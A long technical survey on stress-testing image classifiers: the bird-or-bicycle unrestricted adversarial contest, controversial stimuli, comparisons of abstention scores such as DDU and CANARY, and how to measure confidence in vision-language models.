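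A classifier that survived 90 days could still be fooled by some image, since the result would depend on how hard the attackers tried. But survival would be much stronger evidence of robustness than a high score on a fixed test set, because attackers have the whole classifier and can try millions of images on their own computers, then submit only the ones that work.

### The warm-up and its scores

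Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted a classifier to beat three fixed attacks. The spatial attack tries a grid of rotations and shifts. SPSA makes small pixel changes, guided by numerical estimates of how they affect the classifier's output. The boundary attack moves along the decision boundary, using only the classifier's final answers. The organisers later added common corruptions.

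The project's repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, gives these scores for birds and bicycles. Each is the accuracy at 80% coverage.

| Classifier | Clean | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on the contest's extra images (baseline) | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet (baseline) | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
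| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two baselines were nearly perfect on clean photographs and almost always wrong under both pixel attacks, even though they could decline a fifth of the images. TRADESv2 would have lost the main contest because of its few remaining errors, though it looks close to a solution.

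A second table, for a two-class version of MNIST, supports the case against pixel limits. A small network with adversarial training scored 19.6% under SPSA, while the same type of network without it scored 0%. Both scored 0% under the spatial attack.

Fixed attacks are a weak test because a defender can prepare for them. Brown and colleagues showed this with a few lines of code that add random noise to the picture and replace the classifier's outputs with ones and zeros. The noise keeps shifting the decision boundary, so the boundary attack can't follow it, and SPSA can't estimate a gradient from ones and zeros. This defence stops both pixel attacks completely without improving the classifier, but it doesn't stop the spatial attack, which tries every option.

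### Why the main contest seems never to have started

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the classifier with the perfect scores. They combined adversarial training with a local linearity regulariser, a penalty meant to keep the loss nearly linear around each training image. According to an April 2020 status note in a copy of the project page on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking the submission and preparing to launch the full contest.

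The code last changed in September 2020. On the project's public question list, one user asked whether the contest had been abandoned, and another later asked about its status. The list shows no sign of a launch, and the main contest seems never to have taken place. The design therefore hasn't been tested on what mattered most, how long a good classifier would last against people free to choose any image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a separate competition, run by other organisers, in which attackers could make large, visible changes to ImageNet pictures.

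### Could a classifier win by abstaining?

A defender might try to win by classifying only familiar, clean photographs and abstaining on everything else. The rules set by Brown and colleagues partly allow this. A classifier may abstain on every adversarial image, and defenders may use any mechanism to decide when it abstains. A classifier that detected tampering and abstained on altered pictures would be a legitimate winner.

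Memorising the clean photographs would not be legitimate, and the organisers kept them private to prevent it. A team that submitted many versions of its classifier might still learn something about the private set from the results, so the organisers reserved the right to run further tests. The strategy is also hard to carry out without memorising, because the classifier has to give an answer for most clean photographs it has never seen. Attackers can also take thousands of clean photographs themselves and look for one it gets wrong.

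The objection does expose a gap, though, because the 80% requirement applies only to clean photographs. A classifier could abstain on every picture taken in the rain and still win, but it would be little use in a car. A tester who adopts this design should set a second minimum coverage for harmless variation, such as rain, blur and tilted cameras. The warm-up came closer to this than the contest rules did, because it also scored common corruptions at 80% coverage.

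### What leaving out ambiguous images gains and loses

Brown and Olsson would discard ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, and pictures in which neither class is obvious, such as an aerial view of a park or random noise. Errors on the remaining pictures are beyond dispute, so a single error is enough to defeat a classifier. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) excludes ambiguous originals from its definition of an unrestricted adversarial example for a related reason. If two labels are valid, an attacker could claim success by pushing the classifier from one to the other.

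The drawback is that the contest leaves out much of what this kind of stress test is for. A classifier could give 99% to "bird" for the sparrow on the handlebars, for a teapot and for every fooling image from 2014, and still win. The contest checks for confident errors on two known classes, but it does not test whether a classifier divides its probability sensibly or detects that neither class is present.

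The judges' instructions narrow the test further. The bird or bicycle has to fill at least half of the image, with no part cut off or hidden, and it can't be a painting, toy or sculpture. The heron among the reeds would be invalid because the reeds hide part of it. Attackers therefore can't submit "any image of a bird", although the announcement promised they could. These rules didn't end the arguments either, since users of the repository asked what counted as occluded or as a depiction, and which of the supplied images were unambiguous.

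Three judges are also too few to guarantee that an image is beyond dispute. If one person in five would have doubts about a picture, three independent judges will all be certain about it 51% of the time (0.8³). Brown and colleagues expect an attacker whose picture is rejected to upload a similar one, and at least one of two such pictures would pass 76% of the time. Defenders could appeal to a review board, which would have to catch these cases. Few pictures would defeat a classifier, so asking ten people about each one that did would be cheap.

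### What unrestricted attacks achieve now

Attackers have better tools than they did in 2018. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes a substantial literature on attacks that use diffusion models. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks of this kind and three that change colours. Their target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which they chose because it was the ResNet-50 most robust to small pixel changes. They started with 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly.

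The attacks succeeded on between 8% and 92% of the photographs, so robustness to small pixel changes gave little protection against some of them. But people could tell that the pictures had been altered. The 346 participants rated real and altered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fazlija and colleagues would have accepted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings for real and altered pictures were within 0.2 points of each other, but the gaps ran from 1.1 to 2.7 points. The gap was largest for the attack that fooled the classifier most often, which recoloured parts of the picture, and smallest for the one that fooled it least often.

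This is more reassuring if a person looks at the pictures. A human moderator might stop a lizard with bright red patches, but an automatic system has no moderator, and under the bird-or-bicycle rules an obviously edited bird still counts as a bird. The participants rated how real each picture looked, but not what it showed. One of the diffusion attacks produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. People might no longer give the original label to some of the pictures counted as successes, in which case the classifier made no mistake.

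### Making two classifiers disagree

Golan and colleagues found a way to search far from ordinary photographs without assuming what the resulting image shows. They look for "controversial stimuli", which are images on which two classifiers confidently disagree, and ask people about them afterwards. At least one classifier must be wrong, whatever the image shows.

For classifiers A and B and classes a and b, the simplest score to maximise is

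c(x) = min{ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) }.

The minimum is high only if A is confident of a and B is confident of b. Golan and colleagues wanted classifiers to be able to detect both classes or neither, so they replaced softmax with a separate probability for each class. They then used a stricter score:

c(x) = min{ p_A(a | x), 1 − p_A(b | x), p_B(b | x), 1 − p_B(a | x) }.

Suppose classifier A gives the sparrow on the handlebars 0.9 for "bird" and 0.8 for "bicycle", while classifier B gives it 0.1 and 0.9. The first score is 0.9, but the second is only 0.2, because A has detected the bicycle too. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues used images that scored at least 0.75.

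In their first experiment, 30 people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. The images came from all 36 pairings of nine classifiers. People rated how likely each digit was to be present, and could give high ratings to several digits or none. When both classifiers were conventional networks, which learn only to map images to labels, people usually saw no digit. Training one network on pictures of things other than digits did not prevent this. When a conventional network was paired with a generative classifier, which models what images of each digit look like, people almost always saw the digit that the generative classifier predicted.

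The second experiment used seven CIFAR-10 classifiers and 60 people. A hybrid network, trained both to classify images and to model them, predicted people's ratings best overall. On the controversial images alone, it was not significantly better than the two networks with adversarial training. In both experiments, other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any classifier did.

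Pictures in which people recognize nothing are weak evidence about where a classifier separates two classes. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that an image generator could produce, so that the images had object-like forms. They made 1,008 images from eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship, designed to make the four ImageNet classifiers with adversarial training disagree with one another. Sixty people chose between the two disputed labels, and each image received ten answers.

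On images designed to make two of the four classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer among the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The average over the four classifiers must be 50% however good they are, because each answer matches one of the two opposed classifiers and contradicts the other. An individual classifier could still have scored well above 50%, but none did. In a simulation in which people's answers followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored about 86%.

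Testing avoids this problem when it uses classifiers that had no part in making the images. Seventeen other classifiers, all trained to resist small pixel changes, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, accuracy under pixel attacks did not correlate significantly with agreement with people, so making a classifier more accurate under these attacks may not make it agree with people more often.

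Neither people nor classifiers could abstain in this experiment. Reznik and colleagues report that the classifiers gave their preferred labels an average probability of 0.99 on a selection of the images, but only after the probabilities of the two disputed classes were rescaled to sum to one. To find out how many of these disagreements are confident mistakes in Brown and colleagues' sense, a tester must apply an abstention threshold to the original probabilities and count only the images on which people were unanimous.

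## How to choose a rejection score

A developer can apply an abstention threshold to softmax confidence or to another score, such as how much several networks disagree, how far an image lies from the training images, or how badly a second network reconstructs it. No score is best for every kind of difficult image, and some that detect unfamiliar images very well do worse than chance on ambiguous ones.

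### The main families

In the formulas below, a higher score is a stronger reason to abstain.

Softmax scores use only the class probabilities. The simplest is 1 − max pₖ, where max pₖ is the confidence. Another is the entropy of the probabilities. The two can rank images differently. For example, probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) give the same confidence, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits.

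Logit scores keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The energy score, for example, is −log Σ exp(zₖ). For the teapot with logits of 4, 1 and 0, it is −4.07. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the confidence at 0.936 but raises the energy score to 5.93, so a threshold on energy could reject a picture that matches every class badly.

An ensemble runs the image through M networks that started training from different random weights. Dropout imitates an ensemble with one network, by randomly disabling some of its units on each of M runs. If p̄ is the average of the M sets of probabilities and H is entropy, the score can be the entropy of the average, H(p̄), or the disagreement,

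H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pᵐ).

Both methods multiply the computing time by about M.

Distance scores compare the image's features z with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance to class c is

d = √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)),

where μ_c is the average feature vector of the class and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. An image that is one unit from the average in the first feature has a distance of 1, while an image that is one unit away in the second has a distance of 10. A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It is the distance from z to the k-th closest training image.

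An autoencoder's score is its reconstruction error, Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where x is the image, x̂ is its rebuilt version, and i runs over the pixels. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild digits should rebuild a shoe badly. This score doesn't use the classifier, so a developer can replace the classifier without refitting the autoencoder.

### Sixteen scores on four kinds of image

Weiss and colleagues compared 16 rejection scores, which they call supervisors. Four use softmax outputs, four use dropout, three use an ensemble of 20 networks, three measure distance from training features, and one uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The sixteenth, Dissector, trains a small classifier on each layer of the network and checks whether the layers support the final answer.

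They measured how well each score separates ordinary test images from four kinds of difficult image. The ambiguous images came from their generator, AmbiGuess, the adversarial images from four standard attacks, and the corrupted images from existing test sets. For invalid images, they gave digit classifiers pictures of clothing and clothing classifiers pictures of digits. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for digit classifiers, then for clothing classifiers.

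| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Ensemble, entropy of average | 0.97 / 0.89 | Not tested | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 0.84 / 0.57 | Not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
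| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Kernel density of features | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

Softmax entropy is excellent on ambiguous digits but mediocre on everything else, while Mahalanobis distance has the opposite pattern. Which softmax score is used hardly matters, since all four reached 0.96 or 0.97 on ambiguous digits.

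The autoencoder's results on invalid images show how much a score can depend on the training data. After training on digits, it separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, but after training on clothing, it could not detect digits at all. Weiss and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned to rebuild complicated pictures can also rebuild simple ones. Swapping the datasets lowered the result for Mahalanobis distance by only 0.03.

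The adversarial results are the least likely to carry over to other attacks. Some attacks make the smallest change that causes an error, which leaves the image near the decision boundary, where confidence is low. Weiss and colleagues warn that a stronger attack could push the confidence in the wrong class close to 100%, making softmax scores useless. An attacker could also target the distance scores directly, though Weiss and colleagues expect this to be much harder.

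Their evidence that the pattern holds for every type of network is weaker than it looks. They trained four network designs five times each, but the four appendix tables that should give each design's results all list the same averages, and only the standard deviations differ.

### Why a score can fall below 0.5

The Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.31 means that, in pairs of one ambiguous and one ordinary digit, the ambiguous digit had the greater distance only 31% of the time. In the other 69% of pairs, the ordinary digit scored as more unusual.

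This is largely because the networks had trained on AmbiGuess images, so the ambiguous test images resembled their training data. A score that measures only unfamiliarity should therefore be unable to separate these images from ordinary digits, giving an AUROC of about 0.5.

A further explanation for the fall below 0.5 is that generated images probably vary less than real handwriting, which includes odd slants and broken strokes. The training set held thousands of images from the same generator, so a typical generated test image would closely resemble many of them. Reversing the kernel density score would turn its 0.17 into 0.83, but the reversed score would probably be detecting the generator's regularity, and it would accept the strangest images first.

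Training on ambiguous images also helped softmax entropy. Without it, the networks' average entropy on ambiguous digits fell from 1.22 to 0.73 bits, and for the DenseNet design, from 0.96 to 0.31. A developer whose training set has few ambiguous images should not expect an AUROC of 0.97 from entropy. Distance scores might do better in that case than they did here, because the ambiguous images would also be unfamiliar.

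### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

A system can use entropy to detect ambiguity and distance to detect unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues built Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) on this idea. It needs only one network and one run per image.

1. Train a classifier that resists feature collapse. DDU uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch distances.
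2. After training, fit one Gaussian to the features of each class, with its own mean and covariance.
3. For a new image with features z, compute the density q(z) = Σ_c q(z | c) q(c), where q(c) is the share of training images in class c. If the density is low, treat the image as unfamiliar and ignore the softmax output.
4. If the density is high, use the softmax entropy to decide whether the image is clear or ambiguous.

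The order of the checks matters because entropy is unreliable for unfamiliar images. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that when an ensemble's averaged predictions for two images have the same entropy, as with the teapot and the sparrow, at least one network in the ensemble must be more certain about the image that causes more disagreement. A developer who trains only one network may get one with this same flaw.

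The DDU paper also shows why the Gaussians should not replace the softmax layer. The model that best describes where the features lie generally does not give the best class probabilities, so DDU fits the Gaussians and the softmax layer separately.

On Dirty-MNIST, the main test of the separation, entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but could not detect pictures of clothing. The feature density of a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation separated both kinds of digit from clothing. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without these constraints.

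A second experiment tested whether the separation is useful. A program started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly requested labels for the five images it was most uncertain about, from a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits. A classifier learns little from labels on ambiguous images, so the program needed to select unfamiliar ones. The classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels when the program selected images by DDU's density, but peaked at about 50% when it used softmax entropy. Disagreement within an ensemble also worked well, though it required three networks.

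Most of DDU's gains on photographs were smaller. For telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the AUROC was 0.979 with DDU's density, 0.944 with softmax entropy and 0.977 with an ensemble of five networks. On ImageNet-O, which consists of images that fooled a ResNet-50, DDU raised a ResNet-50's AUROC from 0.507 to 0.594, which is clearly better than guessing but too low to rely on.

The entropy result on Dirty-MNIST also partly reflects how the dataset was made, because entropy helped to select the ambiguous digits. The AmbiGuess images provide a more independent check. Entropy still worked on them, but the ensemble's disagreement had an AUROC of 0.84 on ambiguous digits, almost as high as its 0.88 on clothing. The networks disagreed about how to divide the probability, although in theory they should agree that an ambiguous digit is ambiguous.

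### The dispute over separating the two uncertainties

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested on a larger scale whether epistemic and aleatoric estimates measure different things. They built 19 uncertainty methods and ran 18 of them on ImageNet. For the 12 that support it, they split uncertainty into disagreement (epistemic) and average entropy (aleatoric). The two terms had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods. Images with a high epistemic estimate usually had a high aleatoric estimate too, so using both added little information over using one.

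Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer training examples of the kinds of images people find ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this part by correlating the models' epistemic estimates with the entropy of people's labels. They found a correlation of at most 0.45 and attributed the rest to a fault of the method.

This estimate is probably too low, because people's labels are a noisy measure of ambiguity and noise weakens correlations. When the same researchers compared uncertainty estimates with people's labels directly, almost all methods had correlations between 0.37 and 0.46, so 0.45 is about as high as any estimate reached with those labels.

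de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reject the correlation test altogether. They prove that if ambiguity and unfamiliarity occur together in a dataset, good estimates of the two must also be correlated. Instead, they propose changing one source of doubt at a time.

- Train on between 1% and 100% of the data. The epistemic estimate should fall as the data grow, and the aleatoric estimate should stay the same.
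- Randomly swap the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training images. The aleatoric estimate should rise with the noise, and the epistemic estimate should stay about the same.

On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate failed the first test for every method because it rose as the training set grew. One likely reason is that a network that has memorised a few hundred images is overconfident, which lowers the average entropy whatever the images show. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the epistemic estimate from an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet responded only to the change it should respond to, while the aleatoric estimate responded to both changes.

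These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, but they measure averages over a dataset. An estimate could respond correctly on average and still identify the wrong images as ambiguous. The decomposition also has a limit that training can't remove. Its two terms sum to the total entropy, which can't exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for three classes. If an image is so ambiguous that every network gives each class a probability of one third, the aleatoric term is 1.58 bits and the epistemic term is zero, however unfamiliar the image is.

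Using two unrelated scores avoids that limit. Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, and they consider such pairs the most promising approach. Their Mahalanobis score was the best at telling ordinary photographs from corrupted ones at one level of corruption. But it was the only method they had tuned on that level, and its advantage disappeared at the next.

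DDU follows the same approach, and it was the worst of the 18 methods on the corrupted photographs, with an AUROC of 0.675. Mild corruption is an imperfect test of unfamiliarity because blur can also make a picture ambiguous. Even so, DDU's success with digits and clothing does not guarantee success with mildly corrupted photographs. A developer who needs to tell the two kinds of doubt apart should test both scores on ambiguous but familiar images and on clear but unfamiliar ones.

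### CANARY

Many systems only need to score wrong answers lower than right ones, without separating two kinds of doubt. Plain confidence is hard to beat for this. CANARY (Shin and Kim, October 2026) keeps the softmax confidence and adds a small correction based on the features.

ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, represents each image with 768 features, and softmax confidence reduces them to one number. At any given point, to a first approximation, only one direction of change in the features affects that number. Small changes in the other 767 directions leave it almost unchanged, so a strange image and a typical one can have equal confidence.

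The figure of 767 makes the argument look stronger than it is, because any smooth score that turns 768 features into one number ignores that many directions. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the geometry doesn't show which of the ignored directions carry useful information, so they tested many combinations of features and distances.

Most distance scores repeated what confidence already measured. Comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all the training images, improved a distance score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence. The useful information that confidence missed was in the directions along which training images vary least, and CANARY measures it.

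1. Take the features φ(x) of the correctly classified training images and find their average μ and the 512 directions in which they vary most, the columns of a matrix V. For a new image, remove those directions. What is left is the residual, r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ).
2. Measure the distance from r(x) to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance to a percentile. The number sᵣ is the share of correctly classified validation images with a greater distance, so a low value means an unusual residual. Convert the confidence to a percentile sₘ in the same way, with a low value for low confidence.
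4. Combine them as S = w ln sₘ + (1 − w) ln sᵣ, and abstain when S is low. The weight w comes from ordinary validation images, so the method needs no examples of unfamiliar ones.

Suppose w is 0.8 and an image has middling confidence, with sₘ = 0.5, but a very unusual residual, with sᵣ = 0.01. Then S is −1.48, the same as for an image with both percentiles at 0.23. With w = 0.95, the score matches that of an image with both percentiles at 0.41, so the residual matters much less. An implementation should also set a minimum for sᵣ, because an image farther out than every validation image would otherwise require the logarithm of zero.

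Shin and Kim tested CANARY on 77 altered versions of ImageNet with each of five networks, which makes 385 combinations. CANARY did at least as well as plain confidence on excess AURC in 382 combinations and on AUROC in 379. Its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below that of plain confidence. It was the best of 20 scores in 308 combinations.

The gains were small.

| Network | Weight w on confidence | Average AUROC, confidence | Average AUROC, CANARY | Gain |
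|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

A gain of 0.0088 means CANARY correctly orders about 88 more of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The largest gain in the main tests was 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R.

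The count of 382 successes in 385 combinations makes the evidence look broader than it is, because 375 of the combinations come from ImageNet-C, which damages the same photographs in different ways, so they are far from independent. A tie also counts as a success, and ties are easy to get when w is 0.95 because the score is then almost the same as plain confidence. The result does show that CANARY is safe to add, whereas SIRC, its closest rival, lost 0.039 in AUROC in its worst case.

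According to Shin and Kim, developers can predict the gain by measuring how well plain confidence ranks errors on ordinary validation images. They compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version whose confidence ranked errors better gained 0.08 percentage points, and the other gained 0.42. The trend also appears across nine ImageNet networks, but Shin and Kim have no derivation for it.

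CANARY can't catch an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. Every image in these tests also shows a known class, so the tests don't show whether CANARY would reject an object from an unknown class, such as a teapot. Its overhead is low, at about 50 microseconds per image and 0.6 GB of stored residuals for ViT-B/16.

The same experiments show that a distance score can be misleading on its own. Mahalanobis distance ranked ViT-B/16's errors with an average AUROC of 0.423, worse than chance, but reached 0.807 with ConvNeXt-B. Weiss and colleagues found it better than softmax entropy on corrupted images because they counted every corrupted image as one to flag, whereas Shin and Kim counted only the images that the classifier got wrong.

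### How training and architecture change the ranking

In an analysis first released in November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied how the best score changes with the network. They compared 22 scores on the convolutional network VGG-13 and a vision transformer, using four sets of training images. They sorted the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups and identified which scores tied for best in each case.

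| Images to reject | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images it gets wrong | Softmax scores | Softmax scores |
| Near | Energy and largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle | Energy, similarity to the class average, distance to the decision boundary | Mostly reconstruction error in feature space |
| Far | Similarity to the class average, distance to the decision boundary, nearest neighbours | Mostly scores based on feature residuals, and pNML, a score based on class probabilities |

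The best rejection scores depended partly on how the network was trained. VGG-13 was trained in three ways, and under Deep Gamblers, which rewards a network for abstaining on doubtful images, Mahalanobis distance joined the best scores for far images. The comparison between architectures is harder to interpret because VGG-13 learned from scratch while the transformer started from a pretrained model. Either the architecture or the pretraining could explain why their best scores differed.

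Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the ranking to neural collapse, the tendency of a class's features to converge on one point. In VGG-13, the class averages lined up closely with the last layer's weights, and scores that compare an image with a class average worked well. The transformer's features had collapsed much less.

They then tried to predict good scores for a new network from eight measurements of collapse, without using any unfamiliar images. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for ResNet-18 networks. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the best single fixed score.

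That improvement comes partly from the length of the list, since a random shortlist of the same size also beat the fixed score. The predictor's advantage over the random list was between 36% and 65%. The developer would still have to find the best of the eight scores. For ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted list was about as good as a random one, so the method cannot yet replace testing scores on real examples.

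### Choosing by kind of image

The table gives a first score to try for each kind of image. A system that receives several kinds needs at least two scores with separate thresholds, and some labelled examples of each kind to check them. The row on plain-coloured frames is based on the synthetic test images of Bitterwolf and colleagues.

| Images to catch | Score to try first | Evidence | Main risk |
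|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, of a kind the training set covers | Softmax entropy | AUROC of 0.97 for digits and 0.92 for clothing | Entropy can also be high for clear or unfamiliar images |
| Hard clear or corrupted, when only errors matter | Softmax confidence, with CANARY if confidence ranks errors poorly | Average gains of 0.0008 to 0.0088 from CANARY | Both miss images that look typical of the wrong class |
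| Out-of-class, similar to a known class | Energy or largest logit for a convolutional network; several scores for a transformer | Ties for best in the 22-score analysis | The winner changes with the training data |
| Out-of-class, very different from the known classes | Mahalanobis distance | AUROC of 0.98 for clothing and 0.95 for digits | Results vary widely between networks |
| Plain black, white or grey frames | Softmax confidence | It rejected all of them with a ConvNeXt, while Mahalanobis distance accepted them all | One network may not represent others |
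| Attacker-made | Mahalanobis distance, against known attacks only | AUROC of 0.94 for digits and 0.86 for clothing | An attacker can target the score itself |
| Ambiguous and unfamiliar images that need different responses | Feature density or distance first, then softmax entropy | DDU's results on Dirty-MNIST | DDU's density was weak on mildly corrupted photographs |

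## How to test vision-language models on uncertain images

Vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini take a picture and a written request and reply in words, whereas CLIP only scores how well a picture matches each class name. A model that writes can name the bird in a photograph, explain why it can't, or confidently answer a question the photograph doesn't settle. Before testing such a model, one has to decide how to specify the classes, what counts as an abstention and how to measure confidence.

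### Classes and abstentions in words

A vision-language model gets its classes from the prompt. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to set them for ImageNet. In the open-world task, the model names the object in its own words, and a program finds the class name closest in meaning. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks from four class names, and in the closed-world task, it picks from all 1,000.

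The choice of task can change accuracy more than the choice of model. On the original ImageNet labels, the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 62.0% in the open-world task, where it was given no list of classes, and 43.4% in the closed-world task, where any reply outside the given list counted as wrong. Matching those replies to the nearest listed class raised the closed-world score to 52.7%. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored higher with the list (75.4%) than without it (70.9%). In multiple-choice tasks, accuracy was 10–15% lower when the wrong options were classes that another classifier often confuses with the right one than when they were random.

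Matching a reply to the nearest class is risky in a stress test. If the model rightly rejects a list of bird, bicycle and boat by replying "teapot", the program replaces that reply with a wrong answer from the list. Kisel and colleagues also count every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images that show no ImageNet class. This is harmless when comparing accuracy, but a stress test needs to record replies outside the list separately.

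Abstentions are also harder to count when models reply in words. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) searches each reply for phrases from a fixed list. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on physics questions about videos, uses a second language model as a judge. The judge is instructed to count "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer, and "neither" as an abstention if the question offered two choices. A phrase list can easily misclassify both replies.

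### Three ways to read confidence

**Token probabilities.** The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the options are labelled A, B and C, a tester can read the log-probabilities of those three labels and apply softmax to them. As with an ordinary classifier, the resulting probabilities sum to 1 even when none of the options fits the image. If the model gives A a probability of 0.02, B and C 0.01 each, and the other 0.96 to replies such as "None", the rescaled confidence in A is 0.5.

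**Stated numbers.** The tester asks the model to give a number for how likely each option is. The numbers don't have to sum to one, so a model could rate both "bird" and "bicycle" highly for the sparrow on the handlebars, and rate every class near zero for the teapot. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated numbers with token probabilities on multiple-choice questions about pictures. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on three sets of questions.

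| Questions | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | Calibration error, token | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.913 | 0.697 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| MMStar | 0.740 | 0.590 | 0.284 | 0.217 |
| ConBench | 0.905 | 0.777 | 0.123 | 0.084 |

GPT-4o's token probabilities were better than its stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. Stated confidence does not have this advantage in every model. On ConBench, the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a calibration error of 0.387 and an AUROC of 0.359, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Dang and colleagues recorded a confidence of 50% whenever a reply didn't state one, which may have contributed to these poor scores.

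Token readings can also go wrong for technical reasons. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, GPT-4o's token confidence had an AUROC of only 0.528. But the published figures imply that GPT-4o got just 21% of the questions right, compared with 82% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A mismatch between option labels and answers seems more likely than such a large difference in ability, so testers should check that the label they read matches the answer the model wrote.

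A model's stated confidence may have little to do with the picture. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-4B on mathematical questions with pictures. When they replaced the model's written description of the picture with a different one, its confidence hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons. In 78.5% of the cases where the model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence changed by 0.02 or less. Its confidence was higher when all of its reasoning was hidden than when three quarters of it was.

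Training for calibration did not solve this. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that its training method cut the calibration error of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098. But Yang and colleagues found that the confidence of a 4B model trained this way hardly changed in 82–90% of the comparisons with swapped descriptions. A model can reach a low calibration error by learning how often it is right on each type of question, without checking whether it has read a particular picture correctly.

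Low calibration error on general questions doesn't establish that a model would lower its confidence for a blurred photograph. In *ConfidenceBench*, a July 2026 test of large language models on such questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.069 and GPT-5 Standard 0.067, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344.

The first two readings can be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the model's probability P(d) for each digit d that could follow "0." in its stated confidence and computes Σ P(d)(d/10 + 0.05). If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, it will usually write 0.9, but the formula gives 0.79.

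**Repeated answers.** The tester asks the same question several times with random sampling and measures how often the answers agree. Madhusudhan and colleagues, for example, draw ten answers and abstain if none has a majority. This works with any model but multiplies the computation required, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain.

### Permission to answer "unknown"

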